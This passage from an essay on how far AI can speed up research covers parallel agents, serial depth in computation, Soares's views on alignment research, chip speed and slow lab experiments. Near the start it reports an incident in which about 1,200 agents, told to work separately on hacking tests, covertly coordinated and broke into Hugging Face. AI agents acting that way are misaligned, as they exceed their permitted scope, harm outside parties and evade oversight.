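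Errors also accumulate over long chains of small steps. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues showed how to overcome this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. They had several fresh copies of a small model vote on each move. If each voter errs 1% of the time, independently, a majority of three errs only about 0.03% of the time, and further votes reduce errors much more. The system made every move correctly. However, the researchers had supplied the rule for choosing each move, so the result is strong evidence that many small workers can carry out a known plan, but not that they can find one.

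Since then, models have become able to consider much more of a problem at once, so dividing it into small pieces has become less necessary. An agent can now work for hours with access to its own earlier reasoning, so it avoids the trouble the relay programmers had with other people's notes. Most of the October results came from a single agent following its own train of thought, not from a tree of assistants.

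Teams of agents do best when the work is already divided up. The copies that translated Bun had separate files to work on, but even they interfered with one another's work at first. Agents can also divide up a job themselves, as a security incident at OpenAI showed. About 1,200 agents had been told to work separately on hacking tests. According to Chan and colleagues, they set up a makeshift message board, used it to coordinate, and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. No aligned AI should behave like this.

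### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI put a very large team to work on single famous problems. One concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, and a million-dollar prize had been on offer since 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that such a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop making sense, in a finite time.

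The team consisted of 10,000 agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). OpenAI, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), said that they found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean and verify it. If all 10,000 worked throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century. So volume can help with a single hard problem too, though it is unclear whether this one needed 10,000 agents. A few hundred might have found the same proof in the same time, but finding out would have meant running the search again with a smaller team.

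OpenAI also had a hint, because it began the effort after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium problems, a group of seven that includes this one, had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems with the help of AI for almost a year, and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached it. He also says he got no answer when he asked whether the model had trained on drafts he had typed into OpenAI's coding tool. Even a rumour is useful, because a team can learn from it which problem is within reach. OpenAI tried all the other open Millennium problems in the same effort, and its announcement reports a solution to only one.

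Large amounts of automated thinking help most when there are many separate problems whose answers are easy to check. Nobody has to divide a problem or combine the parts, and a failure wastes only the tokens it used, so the success rate can be low. Examples include searching 100,000 contracts for one clause and screening a million molecules by calculation.

Running many copies of a model helps least when a problem needs one insight that the model is very unlikely to have. The copies all learned from the same text, so their attempts are less independent than the formula assumes. If one copy tends to dismiss the right approach, the other 9,999 probably will too. Chan and colleagues warn that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Varying the instructions or mixing models from different companies makes the attempts less alike, but it cannot produce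 an idea that is beyond all of the models. Some steps in a project must also wait for earlier ones, however many copies are available.

A better model can raise the chance of success where more attempts would not. If the rumour about August is right, OpenAI's success rate rose from about 2% to 9.3% in two months. The problems were different, but the October batch also came from a newer model, which probably accounts for part of the rise. Designer-level AI could therefore spend some of its bulk thinking on AI research, because a better model would improve the odds on every other problem.

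## Which reasoning cannot be hurried by adding more thinkers?

OpenAI's 10,000 agents took about 88 hours to find their proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. A thousand times as many agents would very probably have needed more than a thousandth of that time, which is just over five minutes, because extra agents save time only when each has something different and useful to do and doesn't have to wait for the others' results.

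### Dividing up research

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least double its output, since it can do everything twice. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research may not double its output. If two teams do the same research, the second team's paper is worth almost nothing because everyone could already use the first. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress only to the extent that they can work on different things at the same time and then combine what they find.

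Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, calls tools that let more work be done in parallel "parallelization technology". Software that coordinates a team of agents is one example. He also imagines a robot factory where engineers are trying to make the robots more cheaply. However many engineers join the project, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they must find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would also be parallelization technology, because it would let them test many changes at once.

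Economists' usual models of research already assume that the tenth researcher adds less than the first. But they set no limit, so with enough researchers technology can advance as fast as anyone likes. Trammell adds a limit:

effective research effort = the smaller of (effort available, effort that people or AIs can usefully divide and recombine)

If a company runs a million AI researchers but has separate useful work for only 5,000, it gets the work of 5,000. Trammell thinks that in the past there were usually too few researchers, rather than too little separate work for them. Automation could reverse this quickly, because a company can copy AI researchers much faster than it can learn to organise them.

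The limit affects the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. In the simplest modern version, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast the means of dividing up research improve. If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the limit makes no difference and the explosion goes ahead. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion happens more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise forever. Forecasters often argue for an explosion on the grounds that algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown. In this model that isn't enough, because it doesn't show how many researchers can work at once.

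Researchers can't avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once, because there are too many. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and supposes that each can only be 0 or 1. There would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. With today's technology, storing them all would take a device so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and a good choice depends on earlier results.

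Artificial researchers should be easier to organise than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can read each other's code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects a large, one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies also share their biases. He argues that even if every copy of Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Einstein never accepted the role that chance plays in the theory, while Bohr defended it. Trammell thinks developers will eventually make teams of AIs more varied than teams of people, because they can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain. A designer-level AI could do this work itself, but finding ways to use more researchers is also research, so the same limit applies to it.

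His claim that repeated work is mostly worthless holds for exact repetition, which is rare. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the US Air Force, recommended running competing projects side by side in the early, cheaper stages of development, especially when the advance sought is large. Two teams that pursue the same aim by different routes insure against failure, and the result arrives as soon as the faster route succeeds. Running two teams is less useful if they unknowingly take the same route. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on the future of chip research, warns that researchers who all have agents may rediscover the same innovations in parallel. The paper still expects the detailed methods to differ, at least in the near term, which would make combining them worthwhile.

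Organising a larger team also takes more work. The software engineer Fred Brooks observed in 1975 that the effort spent on communication rises roughly with the square of the team's size, because a team of n members has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 10,000 agents form almost 50 million. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) bases its model of teams of people and AI on Brooks's rule. Few teams need every pair to talk, since managers and written records can pass information along, and agents can read a shared record much faster than people can. But a manager's summary leaves out details, and sometimes one of them would have shown another agent that its approach would fail.

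Nobody knows how low the limit is for AI research. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each population gets in a fixed period. At some point additional agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and the experimenters could see how far better coordination tools move that point. This effect would be hard to separate from the slowdown that occurs on any problem once the easy improvements are used up, however many researchers are working on it. In the paper behind his report, Trammell also suggests checking which past improvements to NanoGPT researchers could have discovered at the same time and which made sense only after an earlier one. We could learn from either study about problems that a computer can score, but a team without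 scores to compare would probably find it harder to notice that it was duplicating work.

### Steps that must come in order

Even perfect organisation cannot help when each step needs the result of the one before. Serial depth is the number of steps in a piece of work that must each wait for the previous one, and it can be much smaller than the total number of steps. One person adding up a million numbers has to do 999,999 additions. Half a million people could each add one pair, a quarter of a million could add pairs of the results, and so on. They would do the same number of additions but reach the total in 20 rounds, so the serial depth is only 20.

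Computer scientists make this distinction precise with two classes of problem, P and NC. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NC contains the problems that many processors working together can solve in far fewer rounds. The number of processors may grow as a fixed power of the size, but the number of rounds may grow only as a fixed power of its logarithm. Adding up a list is in NC, since doubling the list adds one round. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of all the others in turn. Most experts believe that some problems in P lie outside NC.

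*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, calls such problems inherently serial. One of its examples is Rule 110, a procedure for filling in a grid of on-or-off cells row by row. A cell is on in the next row if it or its right-hand neighbour is on now, unless those two and the left-hand neighbour are all on. The problem is to work out from the first row whether a particular cell is on in row 1,000. A thousand processors could fill in one row together, but they would have to finish it before starting the next. Rule 110 can imitate any computer program, and a fast parallel method for predicting it would provide one for every problem in P.

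A computer can skip rows if it has a large enough lookup table. The middle ten of any 30 neighbouring cells will depend, ten rows later, only on those 30 cells. A table of every pattern that 30 cells can form would have about a billion entries and would let the computer jump ten rows at a time. To jump 20 rows and get 20 cells, it would need a table for 60 cells, with about a billion billion entries. More hardware can therefore reduce the number of steps, but the amount needed soon becomes impractical.

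The hypothesis is that many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and the simulation of physical systems, need more sequential steps, not just more computing. Liu and colleagues support it with other researchers' experiments. On four sets of mathematics problems, a model that wrote one long chain of reasoning did better than the same model using the same total number of tokens to take a majority vote among several shorter attempts. On doctoral-level science questions, voting stopped helping while longer reasoning kept helping. In a simulation of a walking humanoid, a controller with twice as many layers did better than one with layers sixteen times as wide.

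Voting is a weak form of teamwork, however. The voters could not share their findings or point out mistakes. The experiments are good evidence that a poll of hasty thinkers cannot replace one careful thinker, but they don't show what a well-organised team could do. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge gaps in the theory. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and the cases people meet in practice may be easier to divide up. An approximate answer may also need much less serial depth than an exact one.

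The usual method of weather forecasting, for example, calculates the state of the atmosphere every few minutes, each time from the previous state, so a ten-day forecast takes more than a thousand steps. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over six hours, so it makes a ten-day forecast in 40 steps. It does not follow the physics in detail, but most people who want a forecast don't need that detail.

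### How safe is the assumption?

Researchers are confident that NC and P are different, but nobody has proved it. Liu and colleagues concede that their way of separating serial from parallel problems would fail if the two were the same. Until October 2026, researchers had similar confidence in some other unproved assumptions.

The exponential time hypothesis, or ETH, concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver has n switches and a list of conditions, each about three of them, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 12 is on". The solver must decide whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. There are 2^n settings to try, and in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi hypothesized that no method can do fundamentally better than trying them all. If they are right, then for some fixed number c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.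 Other researchers then derived many results of the form "if ETH is true, this problem is hard too".

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes OpenAI's proof, which gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than ETH allows. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second method, discovered by an internal Claude model. After 27 years, every result that rested on ETH lost its support. A list made in September of tasks that no AI could ever do quickly might well have included some drawn from those results.

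The refutation of ETH does not imply that NC equals P. ETH was about the total amount of work, and a search through the settings of switches is very easy to divide among processors. But the refutation does make the failure of many clever people to find a better method weaker evidence that none exists. Such failure was one of the main reasons for believing two further conjectures, about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and about finding shortest routes through a network, and both have now been refuted too. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a defence of both conjectures that its author had written about two years earlier but never published.

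The same text suggests why NC ≠ P may be a safer assumption. Its author wanted a theorem that tied either of those two problems to a large class of others, but doubted that one existed. Such a theorem does exist for P. It shows that a fast parallel method for evaluating an arbitrary circuit of logic gates would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. If there is such a method, researchers in many fields have all missed it. This doesn't prove that NC ≠ P, but it is a better reason to believe it than a record of failed attempts at a single problem.

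Experts have also overestimated how fast some problems can be solved. Many computer scientists were extremely confident that two n-by-n tables of numbers could be multiplied in close to n² time. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports OpenAI's November proof that the best possible exponent is 9/4.

Such theorems can have little practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method does nothing cleverer than try every setting on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 switches and conditions. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. A proof that NC equals P could be just as useless for speeding up computation in practice. On the other hand, a proof that they differ would rule out only the enormous speedups that define NC. A problem outside NC could still take one processor a million steps and a large bank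 of processors only a thousand, with the gap widening as the problem grew.

Researchers sometimes find a parallel method for a task that people had learned to do step by step. One example is pairing off n men and n women, given a list of who is willing to date whom. Students learn a method that improves the pairing one change at a time. In the 1980s researchers found methods that need very few rounds on many processors, if the processors can use random numbers and a tiny risk of failure is acceptable. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* that Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf removed both conditions in June 2026, which placed the problem in NC. The new result matters mainly to theorists, since any computer can produce numbers that are random enough, and the 1980s methods had already greatly reduced the number of steps that must be done in sequence.

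### Eighty trillion squarings

Cryptographers have designed tasks to be as serial as possible. In 1999 Ron Rivest made such a puzzle for the 35th anniversary of the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He intended it to take about 35 years to solve, and the solution would open a time capsule. Rivest (2019) introduces the idea in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* by asking whether two women can have a baby in four and a half months.

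To solve the puzzle, a computer squares 2, divides by a huge published number and keeps the remainder. It then squares the remainder and repeats these steps about 80 trillion times. Each squaring depends on the result of the one before, so a thousand computers would be no quicker than one.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, found the answer in April 2019, about 15 years early. He had run one ordinary desktop processor for three years and three months, averaging roughly 780,000 squarings a second. A team led by the technology executive Simon Peffers started about three years after him and finished 25 days after him. They needed only two months, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, because they ran a new squaring method on a chip they could rewire for the purpose. It did about 15 million squarings a second, 20 times Fabrot's rate.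 Rivest said the challenge of doing 80 trillion squarings remained unbroken, but the resources needed for each one had fallen by much more than he predicted. He has since set a replacement that should last until 2034, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

Rivest never had to do the 80 trillion squarings. The huge number is the product of two primes, which he chose and kept secret. The remainders eventually repeat in a cycle, and anyone who knows or discovers the primes can work out where in the cycle the answer lies in a few thousand steps. The task is serial only for people who don't know this shortcut, and for many tasks outside cryptography, nobody can be sure that no shortcut exists.

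### Twenty-five years of thought

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks some research contains long chains like this. In 2022 he described a toy model in which working out how to align a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of those in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four 25-year chunks, and people can't finish a chunk sooner by sharing it.

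With four people on the long chunks, the project takes 25 years whether 180 people or 18,000 work on the short pieces. Soares was arguing against researchers who make AI more capable in order to learn more about aligning it. If dangerous AI is 26 years away and their work brings it two years closer, the long chunks can't be finished in time, even if that work completes all 900 person-years of short pieces.

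A faster mind changes these figures in a way that a larger staff does not:

| | Human speed | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year piece | 5 years | 6 months | 18 days |
| 25-year chunk, all of it thinking | 25 years | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| 25-year chunk with one year of waiting | 25 years | 3.4 years | 15 months |

The last row is another example of Amdahl's law, since the year of waiting takes up four fifths of the time the fastest mind needs. The table also assumes that the chunks can run at the same time, as Soares's figures imply. If each chunk had to wait for the previous one, together they would take a century at human speed and a year at a hundred times that speed.

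Soares based the 25 years on his reading of the history of science, not on a measurement. He sees people such as Einstein needing years of solitary work to rebuild the concepts of a field. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea for general relativity in 1907 to the final equations in 1915. At a hundred times the speed, that would take about a month. Even a month may be too long, since Einstein spent part of the eight years on other work and part learning geometry that an AI would already know.

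Soares also thinks that a field may need a new generation, who grow up with a half-right theory and are young enough to replace it. Most of the wait for a new generation is time spent growing up and studying, which copying a trained model avoids. A developer who wanted a fresh mind could train a new model on the half-right theory, but training takes months, however fast the finished model thinks.

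In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many of them do not finish in a quarter of the time. He observed that each talented newcomer sets off in a new direction. Assistants might make a researcher who leads one of these directions about twice as fast, but a second such leader would not. He had tried several ways of getting such people to pursue one direction together, and failed. He thinks this is because there are very many possible directions, few people have an intuition about any of them, and two people rarely have the same intuition. If every direction led to a solution after exactly 30 years, extra leaders would save no time.

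Soares admits that real directions differ in length, which makes extra leaders more useful. If each takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely, one leader needs 30 years on average, the quickest of nine needs 22, and the quickest of 99 needs 20.2. The first few leaders save several years, but adding more can never bring the time below 20.

Soares's explanation would not apply to copies of an AI, because they all have the same intuitions. A hundred of them could pursue one direction together and speed up any part of the work that they could divide. To guard against their shared biases, a sensible owner might vary the copies enough to cover several directions and put a team on each.

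Paul Christiano, who proposed the tree of assistants who each answer a small part of a question, is more hopeful about dividing up difficult work. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, he expected the first transformative AI systems to learn on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large collaborative projects, at first with many people and later with fewer. On this view, a great project rarely depends on one mind thinking for decades. Most of it can be divided among many workers, and much of the skill lies in putting the pieces together.

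The mathematics of 2026 gives Christiano some support. OpenAI's October results took an average of about three hours of thinking each, and some of the problems had been open for decades. The years people spend on a problem are evidently a poor guide to its serial depth, because they include false starts, other duties and long periods when nobody is working on it. But these problems were already well stated, in concepts that mathematicians had refined over generations. Soares's long chunks consist of finding the right concepts, which he considers harder to share than work such as observing how existing AI systems behave. The results are therefore weak evidence against him. To show that he is wrong, an AI would have to invent a good theory of some confused subject in days or weeks.

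### How fast can one copy think?

Adding more copies of an AI doesn't speed up serial reasoning, but other changes can. The reasoning gets quicker if somebody finds a method with fewer steps, as with the pairing problem, or accepts an approximation, as with the weather. It also gets quicker if each step takes less time, which for an AI depends on how fast a single copy can run.

A person who reads 250 words a minute takes in between five and six tokens a second. A model that writes 100 tokens a second is about 18 times as fast, and one that writes 1,000 is about 180 times as fast. The comparison is crude, because people have thoughts that never become words, and a model may need several pages to reach a conclusion that an expert would see at once. But it suggests that the 10 to 100 times human speed in Amodei's definition of powerful AI is plausible.

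Language models read much faster than they write. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model with 96 layers, or stages of calculation, each of which uses the output of the one before. In training, such a model can process all the tokens in a 32,768-token text at once, in 96 steps. To write a text of that length, it has to finish each token before starting the next, which takes 96 × 32,768 steps, or more than three million. A model of this type also has to write out its reasoning to solve serial problems that require a long chain of steps, since 96 are not enough.

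The time a model takes to write each token depends largely on how fast its chips can move data. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for every token and each occupies one byte. A chip that reads eight trillion bytes a second from its memory, about the rate of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, needs 12.5 milliseconds to read them all, so it can write at most 80 tokens a second. Ten chips that each hold a tenth of the model could read them in 1.25 milliseconds, but the chips have to exchange results after every layer. If the model has 96 layers and each exchange takes ten microseconds, the exchanges add almost another millisecond, and the speed is about 450 tokens a second instead of 800. Even if unlimited chips cut the reading time to nothing, the exchanges would limit this copy of the model to about 1,040 tokens a second.

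Engineers can raise that ceiling. Liu and colleagues call for hardware that prioritises sequential speed, and mention Cerebras, which makes a chip the size of a dinner plate so that data travels shorter distances. A model with fewer layers needs fewer exchanges, though it may also be less capable. Engineers can also use a small, fast model to guess the next few tokens and have the large model check them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. The large model keeps the guesses that match what it would have written, and the output often appears two or three times as fast.

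Some developers have tried to avoid generating text token by token, using diffusion models that start from noise and refine a whole passage over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that for answers of a fixed length, this refinement adds almost no serial depth, however many rounds there are. Such a model may write faster, but it could not use those rounds to work through a long chain of dependent steps.

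Better chips are unlikely to provide another hundredfold increase in speed soon. Processor clock speeds rose quickly until about 2002, when Intel sold a chip that ran at three billion cycles per second. The fastest desktop processors now reach only about six billion, because higher speeds produce more heat than the chip can get rid of. Most of the growth in computing since then has come from doing more operations in parallel, which lets AI companies run many more copies but speeds up each copy much less.

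Speed also costs money. Once a chip has read a model's parameters from memory, it can use them to write the next token for many users at once, which is how companies keep prices down. To run one copy as fast as possible, a company has to serve fewer users at a time and spread the model over more chips. A data centre can therefore run many copies at moderate speed or far fewer at high speed. Running many slower copies is better for 4,000 separate mathematics problems, but high speed would be worth paying for on one of Soares's 25-year chunks.

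## How far would slow experiments hold back research?

A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, and the young need another six to eight weeks to become fertile. A study that follows a gene through three generations of mice therefore takes about seven months. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a biologist would have to wait just as long.

Amodei compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, because hiring more pilots helps little once there are no planes left for them to fly. He lists five factors that could limit a very intelligent AI in the same way: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these factors to slow the AI a great deal at first, but thinks it would eventually find ways around many of them, for example by inventing a faster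 experiment.

How long an experiment takes depends on what a researcher studies. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, so many experiments on it finish overnight. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day, and work with them often takes weeks. Amodei writes that animal experiments usually take months, and studies of people years or even decades. Tests of materials can be slow too. An engineer who needs a steel pipe to last 20 years in a power station can't test one for that long first, and has to judge from shorter tests.

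Many projects also need several rounds of experiments, each planned from the results of the last, so the waiting times add up. Six rounds of a two-month mouse experiment take a year, even if the AI plans each round in a second.

### A three-year project in under four months

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, estimated how long a project would take if AI sped up everything except such waits. They searched for studies, published up to March 2025, that quantified how much AI had sped up a research task, and found 20 figures in 16 publications. Most speed-ups were either below 3-fold or very high, above 10-fold for physical work and above 50-fold for thinking. Based on the lower group, they assumed that existing AI could double the speed of research tasks. For a far more advanced AI that could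 use robots, they assumed a 100-fold speed-up for cognitive tasks, such as reading, planning, analysis and writing, and a 25-fold speed-up for physical ones.

The largest speedups mostly come from single tasks in favourable conditions. An AI wrote an encyclopedia-style article on a scientific topic in eight minutes, while human editors report needing 10 to 40 hours. A protein-engineering project gained much less. It took six months with automation, including shipping delays, compared with 6 to 12 months without, although the researchers thought continuous operation could cut it to a week or two. A company that runs experiments for customers claims to produce data in a day instead of three months, which is 90 times as fast, but by its own figures those customers publish only twice as fast.

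Hebenstreit and colleagues then used a simple formula:

total research time = (time that AI can compress / speed-up) + fixed waiting time

They applied it to an imaginary three-year project, about the length of a doctorate.

| Part of the project | Months before | Speed-up | Months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work | 24 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Laboratory work that AI can hurry | 9 | 25 | 0.36 |
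| Waiting for cells or animals | 3 | none | 3 |
| Whole project | 36 | 10 | 3.6 |

This is Amdahl's law with two different speeds. The wait takes up 8% of the original project and 83% of the new one. Even an infinitely fast AI could only cut the total to three months, a 12-fold speed-up. If the AI did all the thinking and people did the laboratory work at their old pace, the project would take a little over a year.

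The three months of waiting are an illustrative figure, and the answer depends heavily on it. If six of the twelve laboratory months were waiting, the project would take about 6.5 months, and no improvement in the AI could bring it below six. The assumed speed-up for cognitive work matters somewhat less. If it were 10 instead of 100, the original example would take 5.8 months.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects the researchers had led or coordinated. The projects had lasted six years on average, and cognitive work had taken up 73% of the time. All seven who gave an opinion on experiment design thought a hundredfold speed-up was an overestimate. Seven of the eight thought the same about generating hypotheses, and seven considered a 25-fold speed-up too high for carrying out experiments. More of them accepted the hundredfold figure for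 paperwork, with four of seven finding it plausible for ethics approval, four of eight for writing papers and three of eight for publication. All eight expected the scientific community's capacity to absorb new tools to limit progress, and six called this limit major or crucial.

Eight people are too few to settle much. Their doubts about hypotheses and design are about how good AI will become at biology, but their comments about waiting apply however good it becomes. One said that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another said that the effect under study appeared three months after treatment. The blood samples are the smaller obstacle because ten clinics could each take 20, but the clinics would still have to wait three months for the effect.

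### Years of follow-up

New drugs require much longer waits. According to the US Food and Drug Administration, the first phase of human trials typically lasts several months, the second up to two years, and the third one to four years. Suppose the imaginary project ends with a trial that must follow its patients for a set period, and the AI is as fast as before.

| Follow-up | Total before | Total after | Speed-up |
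|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 3.6 months | 10 |
| 1 year | 4 years | 1.3 years | 3.1 |
| 5 years | 8 years | 5.3 years | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 13 years | 10.3 years | 1.3 |

An AI that makes a laboratory project ten times as fast saves only a third of the time on a project that follows patients for five years. Real trials take longer, because patients do not all join on the first day. If enrolment takes two years, the last patient completes follow-up seven years after the trial opens. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could speed up enrolment by searching health records for suitable patients. Cutting enrolment to six months would save a year and a half, but the trial would still take five and a half years.

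Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many patients, so a much better drug could be tested in a smaller trial that fills up sooner. He cites the COVID-19 vaccines as an example of fast trials. Regulators approved them in nine months, and he thinks about two months might have been enough.

One of those vaccines, from Pfizer and BioNTech, shows how a large trial can be quick. More than 43,000 people took part, and less than four months after the main trial began, the researchers had the 170 infections they needed to compare the vaccinated volunteers with the rest. With twice as many volunteers, they would have reached 170 in roughly half the time. Adding volunteers works for an infection that is common and makes people ill within days, but it can't shorten the wait for a side effect that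 takes five years to appear.

### Ways to wait less

Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out changes that would replace experiments or reduce the number needed. Their three-month figure is therefore the wait under present methods, which a designer-level AI that learned biology could try to change.

An AI could save time by running many experiments at once. Suppose a microbiologist wants to find the lowest of 1,000 concentrations of a drug that stops the tuberculosis bacterium, and each test takes a month because the bacterium grows so slowly. Testing the middle concentration and halving the range each time takes ten tests and ten months. Testing 31 evenly spaced concentrations together, then another 31 within the remaining range, takes 62 tests and two months. Testing all 1,000 at once takes one month. Extra experiments can replace extra rounds when the researcher can list all the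 options in advance. But a chemist who doesn't yet know which molecule will work can't start testing improvements to it. There may also be too few subjects, since a rare disease may have only a few hundred patients in the world.

An early measurement can sometimes replace a slow or expensive test. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) proposes an AI agent that would decide for each sample whether a cheap measurement is good enough, and order the full test when unsure. In many alloys, for example, hardness, measured by pressing a point into the surface, gives a fair estimate of how much pulling force the metal can take before it breaks. Hur and Lee warn that hardness is misleading when hidden pores cause the break, and they were still building the laboratory needed to measure how much time their method saves.

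Medicine has more dangerous examples of misleading signs. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. In a large trial, patients on two of the drugs had fewer irregular heartbeats but died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. Misleading signs are a serious problem for research on ageing, where Amodei thinks the most important need may be a reliable marker of how fast a person is ageing. Researchers could use blood samples from studies done decades ago to check quickly whether a marker predicts death, but not whether a new drug that improves the marker also lengthens life.

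Simulation can make some experiments unnecessary. *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) says that finding one protein's structure with X-rays can take years and cost about $100,000, while AlphaFold's database offers 200 million predicted structures for free. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over half a century, and few other fields have a record like that. A structure is also only a first step. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that somebody has to make the protein and test it in a living system to check a prediction of what it does.

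Better instruments and methods can shorten waits that once looked fixed. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated materials laboratory that cut the time for sintering, which uses heat to fuse a powder into a solid, to ten minutes instead of two to six hours. The first human genome took 13 years to read, and a modern machine can read one in about a day. Engineers age batteries quickly by heating them, although heat may cause failures that would never happen at room temperature. A new method also needs testing, so the first project to use it may save no time.

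Finally, a better researcher can choose experiments that are more likely to work or to settle the question. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude can match or outperform leading human experts at designing proteins that stick to a variety of chosen targets. Good designs can save whole rounds of testing. If one design in a hundred works, a batch of 20 independent designs has an 18% chance of containing a success. If one in five works, the chance is 99%, so one round is usually enough.

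Fewer rounds would shorten the imaginary project considerably. If its three months of waiting consist of three one-month rounds, and better choices reduce these to one, the total falls from 3.6 months to 1.6. The speed-up rises from 10-fold to more than 22-fold, even though each experiment takes as long as before.

### Automated laboratories

A self-driving laboratory combines several of these methods. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which software chooses an experiment based on earlier results and translates it into instructions for laboratory machines. The machines run the experiment, the software analyses the data, and the cycle begins again.

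*The convergent laboratory* (2026) reviews work by Sargent and colleagues, who used robots and machine learning to search for a catalyst that would help turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. In five weeks they found one with record performance, and they estimated that conventional methods would have taken 60 weeks. This is a twelvefold gain in elapsed time, although nobody ran the conventional search for comparison. Part of the gain came from equipment that tested 30 catalysts together in two hours.

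That equipment has a throughput of one catalyst every four minutes, but the result for any single catalyst still takes about two hours. Many reported gains are likewise in throughput rather than in the time each experiment takes. Hebenstreit and colleagues credit one robotic chemist with a speed-up of about 40, because it did 688 experiments in eight days and a person would have needed half a day for each. The robot handled 16 samples at a time, which makes 43 batches. If the batches ran one after another, each took about four and a half hours, which is about as long as a person would have needed for a single experiment. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) recommends that laboratories reporting throughput also state how long a batch lasts, how many devices run in parallel and what failed attempts cost.

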